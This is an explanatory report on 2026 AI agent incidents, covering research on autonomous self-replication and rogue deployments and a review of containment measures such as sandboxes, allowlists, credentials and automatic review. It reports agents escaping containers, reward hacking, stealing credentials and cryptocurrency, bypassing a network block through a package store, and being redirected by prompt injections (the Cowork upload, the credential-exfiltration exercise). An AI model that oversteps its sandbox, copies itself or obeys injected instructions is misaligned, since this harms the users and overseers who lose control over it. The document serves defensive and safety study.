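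Bengio's argument is weaker for models from outside OpenAI. Neither Anthropic nor AISI has published a comparable review of how Mythos 5 was trained, so applying the argument to that model is a guess, though a reasonable one. The argument also does little to explain why an agent would wipe a user's folder by mistake, or give up its own run to help others.

The evidence so far suggests that the set-up mostly determined whether an agent encountered a real target and how hard it was pushed, while training determined much of what it did next. Misconfiguration alone can't explain the range in Gray Swan's results, or why Opus 4.7 continued and a newer Claude model stopped, although those two models faced different scenarios. Misalignment isn't the whole explanation either, because changing the instructions and harness cut OpenAI's rate a hundredfold. The evidence that rewarding cheating was the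 main fault in training is good for OpenAI's research model but still mostly indirect for the other models.

### Experiments that would separate the readings

The incidents differed in too many ways to settle the dispute. A better test would run one model many times on a simulated internet, changing one condition at a time. The table shows the results each side should expect.

| Change | If the set-up is the main cause | If rewarded cheating is the main cause |
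|---|---|---|
| Make every task solvable as intended | Out-of-scope actions nearly disappear | They continue wherever cheating is quicker |
| State which systems are real and off limits | They nearly disappear | They fall, but mostly where the model expects a check |
| Give clear proof partway through that the target is real | The model stops | The model often finds a reason to continue |
| Retrain the model with a grader that catches more cheats | Little changes | They fall sharply, even on unrelated tasks |

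*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable loopholes in command-line tasks, so that a program can count cheats without relying on a model's judgement. It also varies how much the instructions reveal about the loophole, to test whether a warning works against cheats that its writer did not anticipate. If a general instruction works only against the cheats it names, better instructions will not stop agents from cheating in ways nobody expected.

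The third row is the hardest to test, because proof that a target is real would be false in a simulation, and recent models often suspect they are in one. Researchers could use the method of the Apollo and OpenAI study and train the belief into the model instead of stating it in the prompt. They would then have to check that the model held it.

Only a developer can run the test in the last row. The developer would train two copies of the same partly trained model on the same tasks, but let undetected cheats earn a reward in only one. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI has stopped using the research model that led the attack but keeps saved versions in restricted storage, so it could still run a version of this test on them.

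## Could such an agent keep running or spread without its owner?

The worst outcome proposed for an agent with a shell and internet access is that it keeps running where nobody responsible can stop it. The agents of July 2026 ran on OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI could end their runs once it decided to. If an agent ran on a copy of a model on somebody else's hardware, the developer could not shut it down this way.

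To keep running or spread without its owner, an agent would need computing power, a copy of a model, the skill to run it, and a way to pay for or steal the resources it uses. It would also have to survive once people started looking for it. Agents have shown most of these abilities separately. In tests, they have also broken into a server, copied a model onto it and started the copy in a single run, but only on servers that researchers had made easy to break into. No agent has publicly shown that it can support itself on money it earned or survive a determined effort to shut it down.

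### From GPT-4 to RepliBench

Before GPT-4's release in 2023, ARC Evals, which later became METR, tested whether the model could earn money, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to shut down. The testers gave it a way to run code, a little money and access to a cloud computing service. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was ineffective at these tasks. In the best-known episode, the model claimed to have poor eyesight to get a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it.

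RepliBench, a benchmark UK AISI published in 2025, covers four areas: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of where they are stored, installing them on new machines, and staying there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families. But a task counted as solved if any of ten tries succeeded. If the tries were independent, a success rate of about 7% per try would be enough for a 50% score. The models had the most trouble with identity checks and lasting deployments.

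AISI's measure of these skills rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Scores on separate tasks can overstate an agent's ability to complete every necessary step in one attempt. If failures were independent, an agent that completes each of five steps 60% of the time would complete all five in about 8% of attempts.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the evidence for autonomous replication speculative and conflicting. It counts RepliBench as weak evidence against and a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues as weak evidence in favour. In that study, an open-weight model copied itself in 70% of attempts, but the researchers had given it access to the target machine. The review is right that neither study shows sustained replication past realistic obstacles, but both are from 2025, and later experiments have combined more of the steps.

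### Breaking in and copying in one run

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research told agents to break into a named server and install a working copy of a model there, along with its harness and instructions. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The table shows results for eight of the ten models they tested.

| Model | Working copies, all runs | Success rate when the model did not refuse |
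|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 43 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 40 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 50 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 of 127 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 82 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 9 of 124 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 of 59 | 33% |

The older Claude models could break in but struggled with the steps that followed. Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 runs but got a copy working in only two. Most of the later improvement came in moving large files and getting software to run on an unfamiliar machine, which are ordinary engineering skills that developers want their models to have.

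The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen's. The 81% therefore doesn't measure how often Claude can copy itself.

The copies could also continue the process. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started from a single prompt on a machine in Canada and spread through three more, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped it. In more controlled tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 9% for the second copy in a chain and 6% for the third. Clark describes a separate study in which agents found weaknesses in about 80% of attempts, exploited them in 53% of those cases and then replicated in 88% of the cases where the exploit worked, for an overall success rate of about 37%. Those agents had ready-made tools to help with the copying.

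Palisade's servers each had one simple flaw and none of the defences that a company would normally add. They also held login details that real web applications rarely expose, and the prompt told the agent where to find the server. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are reachable and vulnerable and have suitable processors, though they did not test this.

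This bottleneck matters because a population of copies grows only if each one produces, on average, more than one working copy before somebody removes it. At a 33% success rate, each copy would have to find more than three suitable servers. At a hypothetical 1% success rate against properly defended servers, it would have to find more than 100.

### Spreading through cheap devices

A model small enough to run on household devices could spread to far more machines. Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied this possibility for Anthropic in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They found that models with up to 30 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) could already do many of the steps needed to self-replicate, but made mistakes when combining them. A model with 9 billion parameters ran on 8 of 9 types of hardware.

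The team also ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that the model produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a 1,000-token script would take about 43 minutes to write.

In a closed test on eight simulated Android devices, GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials. The researchers treat this result as an upper bound because they had left the devices unprotected. They write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if those models keep improving at their past rate.

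Even then, the result might be more of a nuisance than a catastrophe. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that making each copy would probably take a day or more. A network the size of Kimwolf, a criminal network that infected over two million devices, would have only about as much computing power as 40 high-end Nvidia chips. Internet providers could also notice large files moving between devices that don't normally communicate. However, the network would be hard to remove completely because it would have no central point to switch off.

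### Agents inside AI companies

An agent working inside an AI company already has powerful hardware and a leading model close at hand. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents operating on its own without anyone at the company knowing or approving. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

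80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a summary by a nonprofit that gives career advice, traces the motive METR has in mind to the same training pressure that encourages reward hacking, rather than to a wish to survive. Extra computing power can help a model finish its task. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was told to use a particular older model, but the account it was given had run out of credit. It noted that the scorer checked only the output, then found a free model online and used that instead.

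There is less evidence that models try to replicate for their own sake. Air and colleagues report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. They also cite a 2025 study in which over half of the models tested tried to replicate when under operational pressure and with access to a computing cluster. Such attempts can be hard to interpret. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test that asks an agent to balance the load on a service. Starting another copy there may simply be a way of doing the job.

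METR found that an agent could obtain about as much computing power as the employee it worked for. Its ability to plan was much weaker. David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for weaknesses, wrote 16 effective and 16 ineffective plans for getting past the company's oversight, and the best internal models could barely tell the effective plans from the ineffective ones. Rein estimated that a rogue Claude would be caught within days, or at most weeks. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, $5,000 and internet access to make as much money as possible, and it made nothing in any of its four runs.

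Any company in METR's assessment could have withdrawn without public notice, and all could redact their own information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. The assessment ended in March, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. In July, OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack that lasted several days, although this happened in tests that the company's monitoring of their reasoning did not cover.

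### The obstacles that remain

An agent would have to steal a leading model's weights to run that model elsewhere. At Anthropic and OpenAI, two people must approve access to the weights. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule as of May 2026, while 80,000 Hours knew of no such protection at Meta. The weights are also large, at about 119 gigabytes for Qwen3.5-122B, and the most capable models may need much more hardware and specialised infrastructure to run.

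Air and colleagues estimate that renting enough processors to run Qwen3.5-122B costs $5 to $8 an hour, or roughly $3,700 to $5,800 a month. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, or about $700 to $1,500 a month. A criminal could easily afford either, but an agent would first have to earn the money and get past the host's payment and identity checks.

An agent can steal resources instead of earning money to pay for them. One OpenAI agent had already paid with a stranger's cryptocurrency, and others had taken over a Modal customer's unprotected application, as Willison noted in July. But a stolen account works only until its owner or the host closes it. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes in Air and colleagues' tests, while the median time they cite for companies to detect an intrusion is 10 days. That comparison probably overstates how long an agent would go unnoticed, since a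 large model running on expensive processors is easier to notice than a stolen password.

Open-weight models remove the first obstacle, because the agent doesn't need to steal weights that the developer has already published. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the model from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the first machine, although nobody had suggested this. The developer of such a model cannot withdraw the copies. The agent would still need hardware, and the open-weight model that survived may be weaker than the agent that installed it.

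That difference may shrink. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Jie Tang, the founder of GLM-5.2's developer Z.ai, expected to have an open model rivalling Anthropic's Fable before the end of 2026. A person could also deliberately launch a self-copying agent and provide the first machines and the money, leaving the agent much less to do. The first such agent seems more likely to appear this way, although a researcher quoted in the same article said attackers' skill with AI had not caught up with their ambitions.

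As these abilities grew, Anthropic and OpenAI gave them less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy once listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version does not. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay a model's release.

### How close the worst case is

Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's account of the July attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), takes the most alarming view of it. In a Substack post quoted by Platformer, Cotra judges the attack to be "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", in which agents would first take over the AI company itself. The figure is Cotra's sense of how far the agents had got, judged by their number, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, and not the probability of a takeover.

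Cotra also expects leading agents to be able to set up a hidden, lasting deployment inside an AI company within six months. A reader commenting on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* points out that this timeline is for the deployment, not a takeover. To do this, the agents would not have to steal a model, rent hardware or pass an identity check at the start. Their main problem would be staying hidden, which METR had found them worst at in the spring.

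TechSpot's *Anthropic CEO warns AI botnet swarms could soon take over the internet* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an open letter in September that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A persistent botnet is a lasting network of hijacked computers. His forecast goes well beyond the published experiments, which covered a few prepared servers and eight simulated devices.

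Sceptics see more familiar failures. In *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, the blogger ndurner argues that the July agents were reward hacking, and that they neither chose their own goal nor used a mysterious new capability. Martin Alderson, quoted in Willison (2026), pointed out that Hugging Face is unusually exposed because so many of its services run untrusted models and code. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat to smart devices "less novel than it seems". Kimwolf supports that view, since it spread to millions of devices as an ordinary botnet.

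ndurner and Alderson both wrote before OpenAI and METR published their full accounts, but ndurner's point about the goal has held up well. It is less reassuring than it sounds, because METR's case for rogue deployments rests on the same motive. An agent that starts an unauthorised copy to get a better score is reward hacking, and its owner still has to find the copy and shut it down.

Alderson's point makes it harder to generalise from the July attack, since a better defended company might have kept the agents out. It matters less for Cotra's scenario, in which the agents start inside the company. The disagreement there is mostly about whether agents will learn to plan and stay hidden before companies learn to notice them. METR tentatively planned to repeat its assessment in late 2026. If the newest models can reliably tell Rein's good plans from the bad ones, that would support Cotra's forecast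 more than another break-in at an exposed company would.

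## How far can limits on the machine make up for weak alignment?

An agent with no route to the internet can't spread across it. Limits like this work the same way whether a model is well or badly aligned, so they are useful when nobody is sure how well aligned it is. They can make up for a lot of weak alignment when a task needs little access, but much less when it requires powerful access, because a sandbox can't distinguish a database the agent should delete from one it shouldn't.

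How well limits work also depends on who controls them. A company can restrict an agent that a stranger might redirect or that might overstep by itself. But a criminal who runs an agent on a private computer chooses the sandbox and approves the commands, so only the model's provider can restrict it. The table gives rough ratings of eight common measures, assuming the user controls the machine.

| Measure | User jailbreaks the model | Third party redirects it | Model oversteps unprompted |
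|---|---|---|---|
| No network | None | Strong against theft | Strong for other people's systems |
| Allowlist | None | Partial | Partial |
| Disposable sandbox | None | Strong for what is outside it | Strong for what is outside it |
| Few, short-lived credentials | None | Strong | Strong |
| Approval by a person | None | Weak | Weak |
| Automatic review of tool calls | Weak | Strong | Partial |
| Safety classifiers | Partial | Weak | Weak |
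| Logs watched in real time | Partial | Partial | Partial |

If the provider runs the machine, as with the cloud version of Codex, the first three measures also restrict a user who jailbreaks the model.

### No network

OpenAI keeps internet access off by default while Codex works in the cloud, citing the risks of prompt injection, theft of code or secrets, malicious or vulnerable software, and material whose licence restricts its use. On a user's own computer, the default settings also block network access for the commands the agent runs and let it write only in the project folder, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Codex can still search the web, but by default it gets results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of live pages, which makes it harder for an attacker to get new text to the agent.

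Without an internet connection, a redirected agent can't send files to an attacker, and an overeager one can't break into another company's server. Either could still delete the project or write a flaw into code that somebody later publishes. But the agent also can't install a library that nobody expected it to need, read current documentation or test its work against an outside service. Codex reduces this problem by letting setup scripts download software before the agent starts.

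The network also has to actually be off. In the tests behind Anthropic's three break-ins, the prompt said there was no internet access, and Anthropic now lists checking every internet path beforehand among the steps that could have prevented them. OpenAI's sandboxes really did lack a direct connection. On 9 July, an agent that had taken full control of its virtual machine tried to connect directly to the internet, and OpenAI reports that the outbound controls blocked it. The agent then went through the package store, a route that a tester would have missed by checking only whether the sandbox could open a web page.

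### Allowlists

An allowlist restores some of the usefulness an agent loses without internet access. GitHub puts its coding agent behind a firewall with a recommended list of permitted hosts, partly to prevent code leaks. Codex users can choose the permitted domains and restrict the agent to requests that fetch data. OpenAI says finding the right domains may take some trial and error.

The weakness of a list of permitted addresses is that each entry lets the agent use everything at that address. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how the company learned this when an outsider reported a flaw in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to function, so their address was on the list. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions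 and uploaded the user's files to that account, and the filter allowed the upload because the address was on the list.

Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", meaning permission to use every function behind the address. The company fixed the flaw by accepting only requests that carry the session's own key. OpenAI's package store was a similar case, since it could fetch things from the internet for the agents.

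Researchers demonstrated ways to steal data through Codex's preset allowlist, and PromptArmor says they still work. Allowing only requests that fetch data helps, but an agent can still send information out in the address it requests. Allowlists are better at preventing accidents than at stopping determined attackers. For example, a strict one would have kept Claude Opus 4.7 from straying from a fictional company to the real company with the same name.

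### Disposable sandboxes

A disposable sandbox gives the agent a separate environment that the owner can delete after the task. It must restrict both file and network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent with open network access could send out any keys it can read, while one with unrestricted file access could easily escape the sandbox and gain network access. In the company's internal use, sandboxing also made the agent more useful by cutting permission prompts by 84%, since the agent no longer had to ask before each step.

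Some sandboxes are much stronger than others. A container usually shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine it runs on, whereas a virtual machine has its own. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents used a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take control of the machine underneath. No agent escaped UK AISI's virtual machines, but none tried to, so the incident is weak evidence of their strength.

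A sandbox does not protect what the user puts inside it, so an agent in a virtual machine can still ruin a shared folder. Cowork lets users make a shared folder read-only, or let the agent edit files but not delete them. These settings would prevent some of the accidents that users of coding agents have reported. Virtual machines also take longer to start, and companies found that their security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve the logs afterwards, but says this is not the same as live monitoring.

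### Few and short-lived credentials

An agent can't leak a key it never had. Codex's cloud version gives secrets to the setup scripts and removes them before the agent starts. Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine and gives the agent a limited, separately revocable key for the session.

In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee a prompt to run, as a colleague might. Along with routine steps, the prompt told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it, and when the team repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. Training against prompt injections helped little because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outbound connections would have prevented the theft.

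Expiry dates on keys help less than they might seem to, because an agent can use a key as soon as it finds it, while a thief might not find it until after it has expired. The OpenAI agents that got back into the package store on 19 July had also found signing material that let them issue themselves new administrator credentials whenever they needed them.

Narrow credentials also require someone to work out in advance what access a task needs. If that person grants too little, the agent gets stuck and may look for credentials with more access. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that met a login error and began searching settings files for other credentials. A credential limited to one project therefore protects little if the owner's personal credentials are on the same machine.

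### Approval by a person

A harness can pause before a risky command and ask the user to approve it. This worked well in OpenAI's Operator, which asked before sending an email or completing a purchase. Shell commands are harder for users to judge, and a coding agent may ask about dozens of them in an afternoon.

Anthropic's figures from March 2026 show that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reports 97%. Most commands are harmless, so these rates do not prove that users are careless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the actions it checks.

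The August post has better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, although approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

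The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts. But even if real users caught dangerous commands three times as often, they would still miss more than half of them.

Asking for permission too often also leads people to turn the protection off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Users looked harder at larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presented, though presumably often because the plan was poor rather than dangerous. To keep people's attention, developers should probably ask only about a few important steps. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

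### Automatic review of tool calls

A second model can check tool calls instead. Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve a call. It also doesn't receive the pages and files the agent has read, so most prompt injections don't reach it. A fast first check flags anything doubtful, and a slower second check clears most false alarms.

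OpenAI's version reviews only actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside the company, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Without the reviewer, people would have been interrupted 720 times.

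In Anthropic's study, automatic review blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%. Apollo Research ran a stronger test by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The automatic reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it, and the improvement extended to attacks that the company had never seen.

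Real overstepping is harder to catch. Of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted while working for Anthropic's employees, the reviewer missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history. The reviewer has to judge what the user meant, which the first model had already got wrong.

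Review works better against a long attack than against a single mistake, such as one command that wipes a folder. If each dangerous action had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent would have about a 3% chance of getting two past the reviewer and almost no chance of getting ten past it. Both companies' systems also stop an agent after repeated refusals. When OpenAI ran its reviewer on records of the July attack, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested.

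In a commissioned test by Trajectory Labs, automatic review helped a lot, but the choice of model mattered more. Injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.03% of attempts with full access and in 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic review. The newest Claude models averaged 0.09% with no review. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer, so the gap may have changed.

Automatic review takes some extra computing and mistakenly blocks a few harmless actions, about 0.4% in Anthropic's system. It does little about jailbreaks, because it treats the user's explicit request as a reason to allow an action. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that it can't be relied on to catch a model that hides its intentions, or to detect what happens inside the sandbox.

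### Safety classifiers and live logs

Safety classifiers are the main restriction that a criminal using a hosted model can't switch off. They screen for dangerous content, such as code for breaking into a server, so they are less suited to catching ordinary actions that are harmful only in context.

Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. OpenAI says its production classifiers would have flagged high-risk responses in ExploitGym. OpenAI's claim is less reassuring than it sounds because ExploitGym tells agents to write attacks, so a classifier that flags all attack code would flag an agent doing the assigned task as well as one breaking into Hugging Face. Such a classifier would also block defenders, as Hugging Face found when it tried to analyse the attack.

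Watching the logs in real time can catch what the other measures miss. UK AISI is introducing monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions while a test runs. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't confirm that it was a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work.

A delay of an hour would have been short enough to interrupt the July attack, which lasted several days, but it would be too long to prevent a database from being deleted. Live monitoring also requires people who are on call day and night and willing to stop an expensive run on incomplete evidence. OpenAI's staff chose not to stop one in June.

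### The OpenClaw experiment

In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) tested how much protection several layers of defence add with different models. They gave the open-source assistant OpenClaw 47 malicious tasks with each of six models, first without added defences and then with them. The defences were a list of safe commands, rules for spotting dangerous ones, a check of each command's purpose, a guard on actions outside the sandbox, and required human approval for anything of medium risk or higher.

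| Model | Attacks blocked without the layers | With the layers | Extra attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% | 4 of the 8 that had got through |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% | 2 of 15 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% | 8 of 24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% | 2 of 34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% | 1 of 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% | 1 of 39 |

The layers stopped only 18 of the 156 attacks that had got through, and they were least effective for the models that needed them most. On this evidence, a weak model with added defences is far worse than a strong model without them.

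The experiment is a poor test of hard limits, though. Its "sandbox" was a designated folder, and in the first round the researchers recorded attempts to leave it but did not block them. Attempts to reach files outside the folder were blocked only 17% of the time on average. A model has little reason to refuse to read an ordinary system file, but a properly configured container would keep the agent away from the host's files whatever its intentions. Shan and colleagues recommend containers or virtual machines for this reason.

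No real people gave approval, so the results don't show what human review would have added. The second column of percentages can't be lower than the first, because the researchers added newly blocked attacks to the original total. Some of the small gains could therefore be due to chance.

### One repair job under two set-ups

Suppose a customer of an online shop reports that orders placed on the last day of a month get the wrong date, and a programmer at the shop asks an agent to fix this. The agent has to read the report, change the code, run the tests and propose the change to a colleague.

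In the first set-up, the agent works on the programmer's laptop with open internet access. It can use the programmer's credentials, which give access to every project, the live order database and the company's cloud account. In the second, it works in a new virtual machine with a copy of one project and some made-up orders. An allowlist limits its internet access to the site that hosts the code and a package registry. The agent's key lets it propose changes to this project but not approve them, and expires after two hours.

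| What goes wrong | Open internet, personal credentials | Allowlist, single-project key |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in the report makes the agent send every key it can find to a stranger's server | The stranger can enter the whole company | The connection fails, and the only key there opens one project |
| The agent deletes old orders that it thinks are test data | The shop may lose real orders | The shop loses made-up orders |
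| The agent gets stuck and tries another company's system | It can attempt a break-in | It can't reach the system |
| The agent writes a hidden flaw into the repair | A colleague has to notice it | A colleague has to notice it |
| The programmer asks the agent to attack a competitor | Only the model and its provider stand in the way | The attack fails until the programmer changes the settings |

The second set-up still has a gap, because the site that hosts the shop's code also hosts other people's. An injection could give the agent a stranger's key and have it upload the project to the stranger's account, much as happened with Cowork. The shop could close this gap by sending all traffic to the site through a gateway that accepts only the project's own key.

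The restrictions cause no difficulty if the fault is in the code that sets the date. But the fault might appear only with real orders, or depend on a payment company's test server that isn't on the list. The programmer would then have to prepare safe copies of some orders, or add the server to the list and check what else the agent could do through it. With enough exceptions, the second set-up would resemble the first.

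### What changed after the summer

OpenAI's first response in July was drastic. It initially denied all outbound network access to the sandboxes in its research environment, required each of them to run in a small virtual machine, and removed the package store from that environment. Its longer-term plan includes these changes:

- High-risk work may not reach the internet directly or through another service, apart from a controlled service that supplies stored web content.
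- Two separate sets of network controls surround each high-risk sandbox, and further controls are meant to stop a compromised machine from changing its own restrictions.
- OpenAI's own models regularly look for weaknesses in the environment.
- Monitoring of the agents' written reasoning now extends to training and evaluation runs of leading models.
- New tools will let staff stop every run of a particular test or model at once.

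The plan addresses the main faults that the attack exposed. The remaining web service deserves the closest attention because it is another permitted path. In May, agents with access to a similar service used it to set up a relay on Hugging Face, through which they could reach other sites.

Two layers of control add much less protection if they share a weakness. If each stops 99 of 100 attempts and they fail independently, only about one attempt in 10,000 gets past both. But if both permit traffic to the same faulty package store, an agent that takes over the store gets past both. OpenAI calls for independent controls in its report for this reason, but it has not published results showing how the new controls perform.

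UK AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access in a test, instead of allowing it by default. It had judged open access acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

### Can containment work without alignment?

UK AISI concluded from its incident that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries." Anthropic's engineers likewise recommend limiting the environment first and shaping the model's behaviour second. Their best evidence is the theft of credentials in the February exercise and of files through Cowork's allowlist. In both cases, the model's own defences failed and a firm limit could have prevented the theft.

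Others doubt that limits can make up for so much weak alignment. Trębacz and colleagues want agents that people can trust with the same permissions as employees, although they say that today's agents cannot yet be trusted that far. Companies are already giving agents broader permissions. Anthropic reports that it routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected outright a year earlier.

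Ajeya Cotra of METR raises a different objection in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Cotra calls concentrating only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. The July attack supports this. OpenAI rebuilt its package store after the first intrusion, and agents found another way through it within days. But that was an extreme case, with thousands of persistent agents and many impossible tasks. An agent that fixes dates for a shop tests its sandbox far less.

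UK AISI's rule is sound wherever a task can be done with narrow access, which seems true of much coding work. In OpenAI's illustration, about 93% of actions never left the sandbox, and many of the rest were mundane. The rule can't be followed completely when the job requires dangerous actions. An agent that manages live databases must be able to delete data, so no access limit can block every wrong deletion. Backups can make a wrong deletion reversible, but preventing one depends on the judgement of the agent or its reviewer, which is increasingly another model.

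Alignment also affects how often agents attack a boundary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents make 100,000 attempts to escape their sandboxes and one in 10,000 succeeds, resulting in ten escapes. If better training or instructions cut the attempts a hundredfold, as OpenAI's production harness did in some experiments, the expected number of escapes falls to 0.1. But if more capable agents then succeed once in 100 attempts, it returns to ten.
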